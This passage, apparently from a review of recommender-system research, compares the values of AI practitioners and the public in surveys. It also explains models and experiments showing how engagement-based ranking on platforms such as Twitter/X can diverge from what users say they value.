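Women and black respondents gave most values higher ratings. Women made up 40% of the AI practitioners and 52% of the public sample, while black respondents made up 2.2% and 15%. Jakesch and colleagues estimate that these demographic differences account for about 15% of the difference in overall ratings. Hiring women and black staff in proportion to the population might therefore close only a small part of the gap.

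Politics explains more of the difference over fairness, about 27% of it, the researchers estimate. About 52% of the AI practitioners described themselves as liberal-leaning, compared with 26% of the public, and liberal respondents were more likely to choose fairness. When the regression for the five conflicts controls for politics and the other factors, AI practitioners no longer differ significantly from the public on any of them, including performance against fairness.

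Respondents who reported experiences of discrimination were no more likely than others to put fairness ahead of performance, which surprised the researchers.

Respondents who knew machine learning did not give these values lower ratings once the statistical model accounted for whether they worked in AI, which suggests that technical training does not make people care less about them. Respondents who knew user research, the study of how people use products, gave higher ratings to privacy, performance, fairness and transparency. They may have learned to care by watching users struggle, or people who already cared may have been drawn to that work. Most of the gap in ratings remains unexplained. The survey recorded respondents' sector of work but did not compare AI practitioners whose employers had different goals, so it can't show how much of the unexplained gap comes from the employer.

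### Who answered, and what the words meant

Jakesch and colleagues found 156 of their 175 AI practitioners through an open call on Twitter and the other 19 through mailing lists at a large technology company. People who answer a public call for a survey on AI ethics probably care more about the subject than their colleagues. If so, typical AI practitioners might rate these values even lower and choose fairness less often.

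Later surveys give some reason to doubt the finding on fairness. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who build AI and found four surveys that compared their priorities. Privacy came first in all four. Two, including the one by Jakesch and colleagues, placed fairness and transparency fairly high, but the other two placed them below reliability, safety and accountability. Deng and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different samples and settings.

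Jakesch and colleagues do not report how many of the AI practitioners they surveyed had worked on a recommender, and the public sample did not answer as users of a streaming service. The survey is therefore indirect evidence about the designers and users of any one recommender.

The survey's wording also leaves room for different interpretations. It defined a fair system as one that treats all people equally and works equally well whatever their race, gender, sexual orientation or ability, whereas customers of the Chinese platform associated fairness first with prices and paid positions. The survey also omits novelty, which those customers strongly wanted, and such omissions are a common weakness of ready-made lists of values. Jakesch and colleagues acknowledge that they did not explore how groups interpret the values or which values the groups would have added.

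The conflicts also don't specify how much of one value would be given up for another, so putting privacy ahead of performance could mean very different choices. Most people would probably give up a little accuracy to keep their medical history out of a film recommender. Fewer would want the service to forget every film they had watched, because it would then have almost nothing to base its recommendations on.

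AI practitioners may not think in terms of these values when they make decisions. In *From Values to Frameworks*, Roberts and Zarrin (2026) followed up the survey by interviewing 11 people who develop, market or sell AI agents, which are systems that pursue goals with little supervision. They presented dilemmas about agents in manufacturing and asked interviewees to explain their answers. Most interviewees very rarely appealed to the twelve values. Many reasoned from the law, company policy or the business side of their jobs. One software engineer argued that responsibility lies with whoever uses a tool, and asked whether a note-taking program would be at fault if someone used it to plan a robbery. A product manager took the opposite view, saying "It doesn't need to be illegal to be wrong."

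Roberts and Zarrin did only 11 interviews, so they can't tell how common each way of thinking is. But the interviews show how someone could sincerely tick "fairness" in a survey and then settle a question at work by checking what the contract allows.

AI practitioners may also answer differently when they are the customers. *AI Where It Matters* (2025) reports a survey of software developers about the AI tools they use at work. By its baseline estimates, about 95% of them prioritized reliability and safety, and about 89% prioritized privacy and security. That looks more like the American public's ranking than the AI practitioners'. The surveys asked different people different questions, so the resemblance may be a coincidence.

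In *Are We Aligned?* (2025), language models rated the same kinds of values, and their answers were closer to the AI practitioners' than to the public's. A company that asked a model what its users want, to save money on a survey, could therefore get answers closer to its own team's values than to its users'.

### Experts and the public since 2024

More recent surveys include more experts but cover broader questions. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) surveyed 5,410 adults and 1,013 AI experts between August and October 2024 for *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, a report by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. The experts had spoken at AI conferences or written papers for them. Their answers represent only those who replied, because there is no reliable count of all AI experts to weight the answers against.

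| | Public | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 17% | 56% |
| Expect AI to benefit them personally | 24% | 76% |
| Very worried about less connection between people | 57% | 37% |
| Very worried about inaccurate information | 66% | 70% |
| Very worried about biased decisions | 55% | 55% |
| Want more control over how AI is used in their lives | 55% | 57% |
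| Have little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly | 59% | 55% |

AI practitioners and the public disagree much more about what AI will do than about what they want from it. An expert and a shop worker could care equally about keeping their jobs but still differ over AI because the expert's job looks safer. The expert's optimism would then come from a different forecast or position in life, not from different values. The gap over human connection is harder to explain this way, though experts may think people are less likely to lose it.

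Most experts, like the public, want more control over AI in their own lives. The data scientist at a news organisation who was wary of giving readers control, by contrast, was speaking as an employee. Experts also doubt that AI's designers consider everyone's views equally. Three quarters said that designers take men's views into account at least somewhat well, but only 44% said so of women's views.

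McClain and colleagues also compared experts by employer, which roughly compares people with similar training but different incentives. Among experts at universities, 60% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% at private companies. University experts were also more likely to want more control over AI in their own lives (61% against 50%). Working for a company may make people trust companies more, but people who distrust companies may also avoid working for them. A single survey can't separate these explanations, but following researchers as they moved from universities into industry would help.

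A British survey found a similar division. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers, partly to learn whether technology companies' priorities represent researchers' opinions. According to Tech Brew (2025), 25% of industry researchers thought that AI companies should be free to train on any publicly available data, compared with 20% of the UK public. Academics sided with the public, and were even more likely to want companies to get explicit permission from the original creators. The five-point gap is small, but here too researchers' views seem to depend on their employer as well as their profession.

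*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) compared 1,100 German adults with 119 academic AI experts, most of them in Germany. Each participant judged 15 of 71 short statements about what AI might do within ten years. The experts saw less risk and more benefit overall, and they gave risk less weight in their overall judgments. The two groups still largely agreed on which developments would be better or worse, with a correlation of 0.855 between their average judgments.

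One of the statements, that AI "controls what messages we receive", comes close to describing a social media feed. On a scale from −100 to 100, the experts rated its risk at 65.0 and the public at 56.4, although the public gave higher risk ratings overall. Only about 25 experts would have judged any one statement, so the difference could easily be chance. Still, the ratings give no sign that experts are complacent about this use of AI.

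None of these surveys asked about a particular feed or a shop's product list, and many respondents may not have had one in mind. In the Pew survey, 79% of experts thought Americans interact with AI several times a day or more, but only 27% of adults said they did. People who scroll through a recommended feed every evening but don't think of it as AI may have been picturing robots or chatbots when they answered.

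### From what people say to what designers should do

Jakesch and colleagues reject any direct step from what their respondents preferred to what developers ought to do. Even where all three groups agreed, they write, consensus may not be enough to justify a requirement in a specific case. For example, 76% of Americans put safety among their top five values, but a streaming company that made safety its first priority because of that figure alone would be making three further assumptions. It would be assuming that an answer about AI in general applies to films, that people understood what they were choosing, and that the majority's view ought to settle the matter.

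Majorities can overlook people with more at stake, such as the few customers who depend on a food app's allergy warnings. Black respondents rated fairness 0.08 higher than white respondents did, a larger difference than the one between AI practitioners and the public. But they made up only 15% of the public sample, so its average mostly reflects other people's views. A designer who responded to users by giving them the gender-biased recommendations that many of them prefer would be unfair to some of them.

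AI practitioners' technical knowledge gives them some claim to decide, because some of the ratings depend on facts. An engineer who gives safety a low rating for a film recommender may believe that it can hardly hurt anyone. Evidence about its effects on, say, viewers with eating disorders would test that belief better than a vote. But knowing how a recommender works doesn't tell anyone how much privacy is worth giving up for a better film. Jakesch and colleagues argue that the public has its own legitimate knowledge of such ethical questions, which experts may lack.

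Another argument for listening to people, even when they may be wrong, is that they have to live with the results. Modhvadia, who worked on a British survey of attitudes to AI, told Communications of the ACM that a clear idea of what people think supports the legitimacy of AI development. On this view, a survey lets the public influence decisions about AI but not make them.

Jakesch and colleagues similarly propose that guidelines could ask AI practitioners to justify going against a widely held preference. A streaming company that wanted to collect sensitive data for slightly better predictions would have to say why, since the public, the crowdworkers and the AI practitioners all preferred privacy. It might have a good answer, for instance that viewers can refuse and lose only the better predictions. If its only answer was that people would watch for longer, it would have to defend that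 as a reason to override their preference for privacy.

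## Mathematical models of why behaviour can mislead about values

A streaming company that defends a choice by saying people watch for longer assumes that they also benefit more. Designers who want only to help users often assume the same, because behaviour is most of the evidence they have. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, use a mathematical model to show how this assumption can be wrong. They compare the designer to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after seeing a guest empty it, when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

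The platform in their model aims only to make users happy. If it fails them, the cause must be the professional habit of inferring preferences from behaviour, not the designers' own values or their employer's pursuit of revenue.

### An impulsive self and a reflective self

The model splits each user in two. "System 1" is impulsive and reacts to whatever is on the screen, while "system 2" looks ahead and weighs up the benefits. Kleinberg and colleagues treat system 2's preferences as the person's actual ones. The user goes through a feed one item at a time, and these quantities describe the visit:

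- v is the benefit of an item to system 2 while it still wants more, and v̄ is the average of v.
- W is the benefit the user would have got by spending the same time on something else.
- q is the probability, after each item, that system 2 still wants more.
- u is the appeal of an item to system 1.
- p is the probability that u is above zero. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

If u is above zero, the user moves on to the next item without considering whether to leave. Otherwise system 2 takes over, and the user leaves if they have had enough. System 2 also determines whether the user opens the app at all. This decision takes into account the time the user would expect to lose to system 1, and the user stays away if the whole visit would do more harm than good.

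A visit therefore has two phases. In the first, system 2 still wants more. This phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each item brings a net benefit of v̄ − W. In the second, system 2 has had enough, but system 1 keeps the user there for another p/(1 − p) items on average. These bring no benefit and cost W each. Adding the phases together gives the expected number of items viewed, T, and the expected net benefit, S:

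T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If S would be negative, the user stays away and both are zero. The platform can record T but not S.

### A feed with two kinds of video

In an invented example, a video app offers science videos and gossip clips, both with W = 1 and q = 0.8. Science videos have an average benefit of 3 and no moreishness. Gossip clips have an average benefit of 2, so they are still worth watching, but their moreishness is 0.9. Kleinberg and colleagues show that a random mixture behaves like a single kind of content with the weighted average of these figures.

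| Share of gossip clips | v̄ | p | Items viewed (T) | Net benefit (S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0 | 0 | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 0.45 | 5.8 | 6.7 |
| 80% | 2.2 | 0.72 | 7.6 | 3.4 |
| 90% | 2.1 | 0.81 | 9.3 | 1.2 |
| 100% | 2.0 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |

With an even mixture, the user watches five items out of interest and about 0.8 more on impulse. The net benefit is 5 × 1.5 − 0.8, or about 6.7.

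A team that raised the share of clips from 50% to 80% in an A/B test would lengthen sessions by 30%. It would probably launch the change, although the benefit to users would fall by about half. Sessions are longest, at about 10.3 items, when clips make up roughly 93.5% of the feed, but at that point the user gains almost nothing from a visit. If the share rises any further, the user stops visiting, which Kleinberg and colleagues call going "cold turkey", and engagement collapses after its steady climb.

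Suppose the team had instead kept the all-science feed and made the videos more absorbing, so that q rose to 0.9. Sessions would lengthen from five items to ten, much as they did with the clips, but the net benefit would double to 20. The team can't tell from session length alone which kind of change it has made.

Engagement can mislead even when users aren't acting on impulse. Someone with a dripping tap may get more from one short repair video than from a ten-part series, but the series keeps them watching for longer. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever the most engaging content is worse for the user than the best available, it is either more moreish than the best content or, like the repair series, holds system 2's interest for longer with less valuable items. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024) also models users who always choose the option that benefits them most, but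 it still has to track engagement and benefit separately, because a click on a favourite film counts the same as a click on a barely tolerable one.

A more reassuring result is that maximising engagement gives users nearly the best feed they could have if nothing in it is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. A platform can look for signs of whether this is its situation by checking whether people report more satisfaction after longer sessions, or whether fewer people visit at all as sessions lengthen. An average over only those who still visit would miss the people who have given up.

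The model shows that longer use can go with less benefit, but not how common this is, because Kleinberg and colleagues used illustrative numbers and did not estimate p, q or v̄ for a real platform. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that fast, emotional reactions are over-represented in behavioural records, but does not measure this. Even detailed data may not settle the question. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a study of Netflix, estimates how much engagement the company's recommender adds but makes no precise claim about how much better off viewers are, because the same choices can have several explanations, each with different implications for viewers' welfare.

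### Inferring value from an anchor

Another approach is to estimate value from several behaviours at once, since no log records it directly. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) does this for notifications that Twitter sent to millions of users about tweets they might like. Here "value" means only whether someone values a particular notification (V = 1 if they do, 0 if they don't), so it is much narrower than a value such as privacy. The aim is to find P(V = 1 | behaviours), the probability that the person values the notification given everything they did with it.

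The method needs one behaviour, the anchor, whose meaning the designer is willing to assume. Milli and colleagues chose the "See less often" button and assumed that nobody presses it on a notification they value:

P(V = 1 | See less often) = 0

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this helps. Suppose people value half of all notifications and press the button on 5% of the total. Since they never press it on notifications they value, they must press it on 10% of the rest. If they press it on only 1% of the notifications they reply to, then they don't value about a tenth of those and do value the other 90%. The designer can therefore estimate how strongly a reply indicates value instead of guessing a weight for it.

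The calculation depends on the anchor being reliable. Suppose people who often reply to their friends get so many notifications that they press the button on 4% of the tweets they reply to, just to reduce the number of notifications. They value all the tweets they reply to, but the same arithmetic would imply that 40% of them were unwanted. The recommender would then treat replies as much weaker evidence of value than they are, and collecting more data would not correct the mistake.

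The actual method also allows whether a user presses the button to depend on things other than value. It uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of which variables influence which. The anchor must provide some information about value whatever else the user did, and must not influence the other behaviours. Milli and colleagues also assume that once someone has pressed the button, whether they opened the notification first gives no further information about whether they valued it.

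The estimates depended heavily on including the right links in the diagram. People often open a notification to find out what it is before rejecting it. When Milli and colleagues left out the links from clicking and opening to the button, the model treated those extra rejections as evidence that people disliked what they clicked on. The table shows the estimated probability of value after each behaviour, starting from 0.5.

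| Behaviour | Without the links | With the links |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked on the notification | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Watched the video | 0.25 | 0.77 |
| Stayed on the tweet for over 12 seconds | 0.25 | 0.95 |
| Replied | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| Retweeted | 0.72 | 0.96 |

Both columns use the same data and the same anchor. Milli and colleagues preferred the second because it fitted their expectations, for example that any of these behaviours should make value more likely. That is a sensible check, but it means the designers' beliefs about users helped to select the model. They also had to assume that notifications sent at random had no value to anyone, and that users valued half of those an algorithm chose. The order of the behaviours is therefore more informative than the exact figures. Milli and colleagues recommend checking such estimates against surveys but don't report doing so.

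They decided against using the "favorite" button as a positive anchor because people also use it to bookmark a tweet or end a conversation.

A designer who keeps the usual weighted sum of behaviours can still apply part of this reasoning. Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, show that users do better when the largest weights go to behaviours that indicate value reliably and that the system can predict with little error. A heavy weight on replies adds mostly noise if the system predicts them badly, even though a reply may be an excellent sign of value. They also consider how easily content producers can manipulate each behaviour. When they applied the framework to about 70 million web links shared on Facebook, the weights that were best for users also reduced misinformation, although they had not set out to reduce it.

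### Why people's answers can mislead too

Users who press "See less often" are stating a preference, so the anchor method gives more weight to what people say than to what they do. However, what people say about themselves can also be wrong.

One problem is that people misjudge what they will want later. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, describe how one of them joined Netflix when it still sent DVDs by post, ordered *Lawrence of Arabia*, which lasts nearly four hours, and returned it unwatched four months later. A recommender that relied on the order would have suggested more long epics for evenings when this person didn't want them. Yet the order wasn't simply a mistake, because this person eventually watched the film on a 15-hour flight.

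Self-image can also distort what people say they want. Someone may ask for serious news because they would like to be the kind of person who reads it. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, tried to reduce this effect by having 20 young Americans put together a news feed for an imaginary person, since it is less embarrassing to include gossip in someone else's feed. But people may also choose worthier news for others than they would read themselves, so the exercise could replace one distortion with another.

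Survey answers also depend on how the question is worded. A viewer could honestly say both that they enjoyed a gossip clip and that it wasn't worth their time. According to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), several platforms found that at least one of their models for predicting survey answers also tracked user retention, but that this depended on the wording of the question and on how they defined retention. If a company keeps whichever wording best predicts retention, it is again pursuing its own goal, through a survey that was supposed to measure what users value.

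Ranking a feed by users' stated preferences can create other faults even when their answers are accurate. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, found that this kind of ranking might show people more of the views they already hold.

A deeper objection to treating the reflective self as the real one is that there may be no fully rational self, with a settled list of preferences, for a model to uncover. Someone who planned to watch a lecture but spent the evening laughing at comedy clips after a bad day has not obviously acted against their own interests. Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, question whether recommender systems deal in genuine information about welfare-relevant preferences at all. On that view, better estimates would not be enough, and the field would need a clearer account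 of what makes a recommendation good for someone. People's behaviour and their answers to questions are both evidence of their values, but neither is conclusive, and when the two conflict, a designer can't decide which to follow from the data alone.

### Temptation, alternatives and the effort of steering a feed

Anwar and colleagues, whose paper appeared at a conference in 2025, extend the two-selves idea from how long people stay to what they choose. Each item has an enrichment, its real benefit to the user, and a temptation, its immediate appeal. People pick the option with the highest score:

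choice score = λ × enrichment + (1 − λ) × temptation

λ is the weight, from 0 to 1, that a person gives to enrichment. Ratings follow the same formula with a higher λ, so temptation can influence them too, though less than it influences choices. The options also include anything the person could do away from the platform. The figures below are invented and use λ = 0.25.

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
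|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 8 | 2 | 3.50 |
| Popular science show | 5 | 6 | 5.75 |
| Gambling online (off the platform) | 1 | 6 | 4.75 |
| Studying for an exam (off the platform) | 9 | 3 | 4.50 |

Someone about to gamble would ignore the documentary but watch the science show, and gain 5 instead of 1. The same show harms a student who would otherwise study, by cutting their gain from 9 to 5. The student is better off being recommended the documentary, because they will ignore it and study. To help users, a platform therefore has to know something about their lives outside the app.

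Anwar and colleagues tested their recommender only in simulations, where it beat systems based on clicks or ratings alone. One simulation used real film ratings, but the researchers had to generate the clicks themselves and assume that temptation had not affected the ratings. The results show that the method works if people behave as the model describes.

Users can also try to train the recommender themselves. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, calculates how far ahead they would have to plan. Take someone who wants calm music while working but gets distracted by a favourite singer. Calm music is worth 10 to them and the singer 8, but the singer keeps them listening twice as long, so an algorithm that maximises engagement prefers the singer. Refusing to listen teaches it otherwise, at a cost of 8 each time. If enough other listeners want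 the singer, refusing pays off only for a user whose planning horizon is longer than

10/(10 − 8) = 5 recommendations.

A button for signalling disinterest, which takes a small effort (0.5) to use, would shorten the required planning horizon to 3.25. People who don't plan that far ahead end up serving the algorithm's goal. The result assumes that users know exactly what each kind of music is worth to them and that the algorithm has access to their strategies, so in practice users could well need to plan further ahead.

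*Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) applies similar ideas to travel. It defines regret as what the user lost by following a recommendation. In recommender research, the term usually means what the system lost by making a poor one.

Platforms can also suggest breaks. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, a break is an item with little value and little moreishness, which gives system 2 a chance to end the session. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a similar intervention on a large short-video platform. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform promoted clips of celebrities urging viewers to go to bed. Late-night use rose by 14.75% among the users selected for the campaign, and their overall use stayed higher for weeks afterwards.

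A celebrity video is not much like the dull pause in the model, so the experiment doesn't refute it. But the model keeps the content fixed, whereas a real recommender updates on every response. Luo and colleagues conclude that the campaign showed the system had underestimated users' appetite for celebrity videos, and that the system went on recommending related ones. They describe this as correcting an error about users' true preferences. A viewer who had wanted to be asleep by two might disagree, and the viewing records could not show who was right.

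## Experiments comparing engagement ranking with what users say they value

Researchers have started asking people directly whether they want what their feeds show them. Many of these studies use a browser extension that copies a person's feed, and sometimes reorders it, without the platform's help. Most took place in the United States, and several concern X, formerly Twitter.

### Twitter's ranking and a chronological baseline

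In February 2023, Milli and colleagues audited Twitter's engagement ranking. They registered their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance, so they couldn't simply pick out the most striking results afterwards. Their 806 participants lived in the United States, used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts.

For each person, the researchers collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. The most recent tweets are a useful baseline because they depend on whom the person follows. Someone who follows angry people will see angry tweets in either list, so any extra anger in the ranked list is probably due to the ranking.

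Participants then read all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The table shows how answers about the ranked tweets differed from answers about the chronological ones, in standard deviations (a measure of how much the answers vary).

| What participants rated | Tweets | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | All | +0.47 |
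| Anger expressed by the author | Political | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | All | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | All | +0.12 |
| Partisanship | Political | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the author's political opponents | Political | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the opposing side | Political | −0.17 |
| Reader's wish to see such tweets | All | +0.06 |
| Reader's wish to see such tweets | Political | −0.18 |

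If the answers followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 would mean that about 68% of ranked tweets were angrier than the average chronological tweet, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

Overall, people wanted the ranked tweets slightly more than the chronological ones, but they wanted the ranked political tweets less than the chronological political ones. Twitter's live tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked timeline, so an engineer who looked only at time spent would have had no reason to suspect a problem with the political tweets.

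Milli and colleagues expected the ranked tweets to make readers happier and less angry, because a company that tests its ranking for retention should favour posts that people enjoy. Readers felt happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. *PNAS Nexus* published the audit in March 2025, with the same effect sizes as the preprint.

### Ranking tweets by stated preference

The researchers also built a third list for each person. They gave each of the roughly twenty tweets 1 point if the person wanted to see more like it, 0 if the person was indifferent and −1 if the person didn't want it. They kept the ten highest-scoring tweets, breaking ties at random. This list contained more happiness and less anger, sadness, partisanship and hostility than Twitter's ranking.

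However, nearly all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Suppose Twitter shows a Democrat two tweets attacking Republicans and two attacking Democrats. If the Democrat rejects only the attacks on Democrats, the new list has half as many hostile tweets, all aimed at Republicans. The lists also contained fewer tweets of any kind from the other side, so a feed built this way might reinforce people's existing views.

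Reflection may not correct this bias. Earlier research on Facebook found that engagement ranking favoured posts from people of the user's own race or religion, and that ranking by stated preference reduced the effect. Milli and colleagues found the opposite for political parties. They suggest that people may prefer their own party deliberately, not only on the kind of impulse that two-selves models describe.

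When the researchers broke ties in the ranking by putting less hostile tweets first, participants saw far fewer hostile tweets without seeing more from their own side. But the participants had not asked for that rule, so a designer who adopted it would be adding a value of their own, even if many users share it.

The stated-preference lists came from a very small pool of tweets, about half of which Twitter had already selected for engagement. The pool might have contained no polite tweets from the other party, even for a user who would have welcomed them. The participants were also younger than Twitter users in a national survey (53% were under 35, compared with 33%) and more likely to be Democrats (56%, compared with 43%). Because people tend to follow accounts that the ranking shows them, even the chronological baseline partly reflects past rankings.

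Twitter became X in July 2023 and has since revised its ranking system, so these effect sizes may not hold for today's feed.

### Which values X's ranking promotes

A later audit also found a mismatch on X. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied 715 American users in September and October 2024. They compared users' values with the values that posts express, rather than asking users about individual posts.

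They used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of 19 basic values found across many cultures, such as caring, tradition, achievement and pleasure. The theory arranges these values in a circle, where neighbouring values, such as caring and tolerance, tend to go together and opposite values, such as caring and achievement, tend to conflict.

A language model labelled the values in each post from the accounts a person followed. The researchers then estimated which values made a post more likely to appear in the ranked "For You" feed, and compared the order of those values with the person's priorities. A correlation of 1 means the two orders match, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means they are opposite.

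Posts from followed accounts matched people's values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30. The values that the ranking promoted had a slight negative correlation with people's own, at −0.15. The ranking favoured posts about obeying rules, social order and tradition over posts about caring and dependability.

| Correlation with the person's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
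| Posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |
| Posts the ranking promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |

In a second study by the same team, the last figure was −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans, so the mismatch doesn't affect all users equally.

People's likes and reposts matched their values, but their replies mostly did not, perhaps because people often reply to argue. The code Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. A Democrat who argues with a post about law and order may therefore see more such posts and argue with those too.

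If Epstein and colleagues are right, much of the gap comes from a weight that the company chose, and the company could narrow the gap by changing that one number. But the evidence about replies is thin. The researchers recorded 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and only 6.8% of these, or about 65, were replies. They say that their explanation still needs a causal test.

### Feeds ranked by values that users choose

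Users could also set the weights themselves. Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, built a system that reorders a person's X feed by Schwartz's 19 values. It works in five steps:

1. A browser extension collects 200 or more posts from the person's For You feed.
2. GPT-4o, a language model made by OpenAI, scores each post from 0 to 6 on each value. A score of 0 means that the post doesn't express the value or contradicts it.
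3. Each value receives a weight between −1 (show less) and 1 (show more).
4. The system multiplies each of the post's scores by the matching weight and adds the results.
5. It sorts the posts from the highest total to the lowest, and keeps X's order where totals are equal.

In the invented example below, a user sets caring to 1 and achievement to −0.5, and leaves the other 17 values at 0.

| X's order | Post | Caring | Achievement | Total | New order |
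|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Joke about a film star | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | News of a colleague's promotion | 0 | 6 | −3 | 4 |
| 3 | Appeal for blood donors | 6 | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| 4 | Student thanks a teacher after winning a prize | 2 | 5 | −0.5 | 3 |

One term in the score can cancel out another, as in an additive engagement ranking. In one example, the user asked for caring posts, but a student's thank-you post ranks below a joke because it also mentions a prize.

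Another weakness of the scale is that a cruel post and a weather forecast both score 0 for caring, so a user can't push the cruel post below the forecast just by asking for more caring posts.

The labels were about as reliable as one person's judgment. On 4,562 posts that people had already rated, the model's scores differed from the average human rating by 0.95 points, while individual raters differed from the average of the other raters by 1.07 points.

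### Can people recognise their own values in a feed?

In the first experiment, in March 2025, 141 people filled in a 57-item questionnaire about their values. They then saw four pairs of feeds made from their own posts. One feed in each pair kept X's order, and the other ranked the posts by one of the person's most important values. The feeds had no identifying labels and appeared in random positions. For each pair, they had to say which feed contained more content reflecting that value.

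Participants chose correctly in 76.1% of trials, but some values were much easier to recognise than others. They identified 89.7% of the feeds ranked by caring, but only 47.1% of those ranked by "interpersonal conformity" (avoiding upsetting or harming others). The second figure is about what guessing would produce, although only 17 people saw such a feed.

In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights with sliders. Depending on their group, they could move up to one, two, three, four, five or all 19. People who moved one slider later recognised their feed 72.6% of the time, compared with 61.5% for those who moved more than one. Among people who moved more than one, recognition did not fall significantly as they moved more sliders.

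Guessing alone would give 50%, so these figures overstate how often people could tell the feeds apart. If people guess whenever they can't tell, a score of 72.6% means they recognised the feed about 45% of the time, and a score of 61.5% means about 23%. Someone who cares about several values at once would therefore often be unable to tell whether the controls had worked.

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues used Kendall's tau to measure how far the new order departed from X's. Tau compares every possible pair of posts:

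τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) / all pairs

Two identical lists have a tau of 1, and a list compared with its reverse has a tau of −1. The four posts in the example above form six pairs. The joke stays ahead of the promotion and the student's thanks, and the appeal stays ahead of the thanks. The other three pairs swap order, so tau is (3 − 3)/6 = 0.

Among the 47 people who could move every slider, tau averaged 0.06, so X's order was almost unrelated to the order their chosen weights produced. The researchers conclude that current ranking doesn't reflect the values users want to see. But shuffling the posts at random would also give an average of about 0. Tau measures only how much the two orders differ, so a low value isn't evidence that the new order was better. It also doesn't measure the effect of X's earlier selection of these posts from a much larger pool.

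The experiments tested whether people could recognise a feed, not whether they were better off with it. A user might correctly identify the feed full of caring posts but find it dull. Users might also want different values in a feed from those they live by. An ambitious person, for example, may not want to read about other people's promotions. The slider settings matched people's questionnaire answers only moderately, with an average correlation of 0.39.

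### Helping people describe what they want

Sliders work only if people know what to ask for. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), Popowski, Wu and colleagues asked 400 people to describe the feed they wanted on Bluesky, a social network that lets users build their own feeds. People often leave out important decisions. For instance, someone who asks for light-hearted humour may not have thought about how much sarcasm they want.

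Participants first wrote a description of the feed they wanted. Some then had an interview with a language model about the feed's purpose, its topics, and the kinds of post that would help or spoil it. The others received similar instructions but revised their descriptions alone. The researchers then built feeds of real posts from the descriptions.

After the interview, 48% of people preferred the new feed to the one based on their first description, 29% preferred the original and 23% were neutral. People who revised their descriptions alone were split almost evenly. The interview questions, and not just the extra time, seem to have helped people describe what they wanted, much as Friedman's repeated "Why?" does in an interview about values.

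If people dislike a feed built from their own answers, the problem may be the question they were asked. But even a long interview can make the feed worse. Popowski and colleagues didn't test whether people would still like their feeds after weeks of use.

### Designing a feed for an imagined person

Kim and colleagues had 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 act as the designers. Before the interviews, the researchers used a survey to test whether participants' behaviour matched what they said they wanted. Participants had one minute to scroll through eight news posts and react as they would on social media. They then saw eight posts of the same types and divided ten coins among them, giving more coins to the types they wanted in an ideal feed. The researchers counted a mismatch when someone engaged with a low-quality type of post, such as a conspiracy theory, but gave that type at most one coin.

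The researchers wanted to learn how people explain the gap, so they excluded four people who didn't show one. The study therefore doesn't measure how common the gap is. The threshold for showing a gap is also loose. A person with no strong preferences might spread the ten coins as evenly as possible over the eight posts, leaving most posts with one coin each. That person could then qualify by clicking on one of those posts.

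In the interviews, participants chose a liberal activist, an undecided 18-year-old or a young conservative, and named the values that should guide that person's feed. They then selected posts from a set of 15 and put them in order. Eleven participants mentioned accuracy or trustworthiness, while only five mentioned entertainment. The values sometimes conflicted. For example, one participant hesitated over a post that seemed factually accurate but likely to cause ill feeling between the parties.

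The researchers then showed participants the same posts ranked by their original engagement on Facebook. The feeds participants had made had even less in common with this ranking than randomly generated feeds did. Most participants were more satisfied with their own feed, but they had just made it and knew which feed was which. The engagement ranking was also crude, because it did not adapt to the imagined person.

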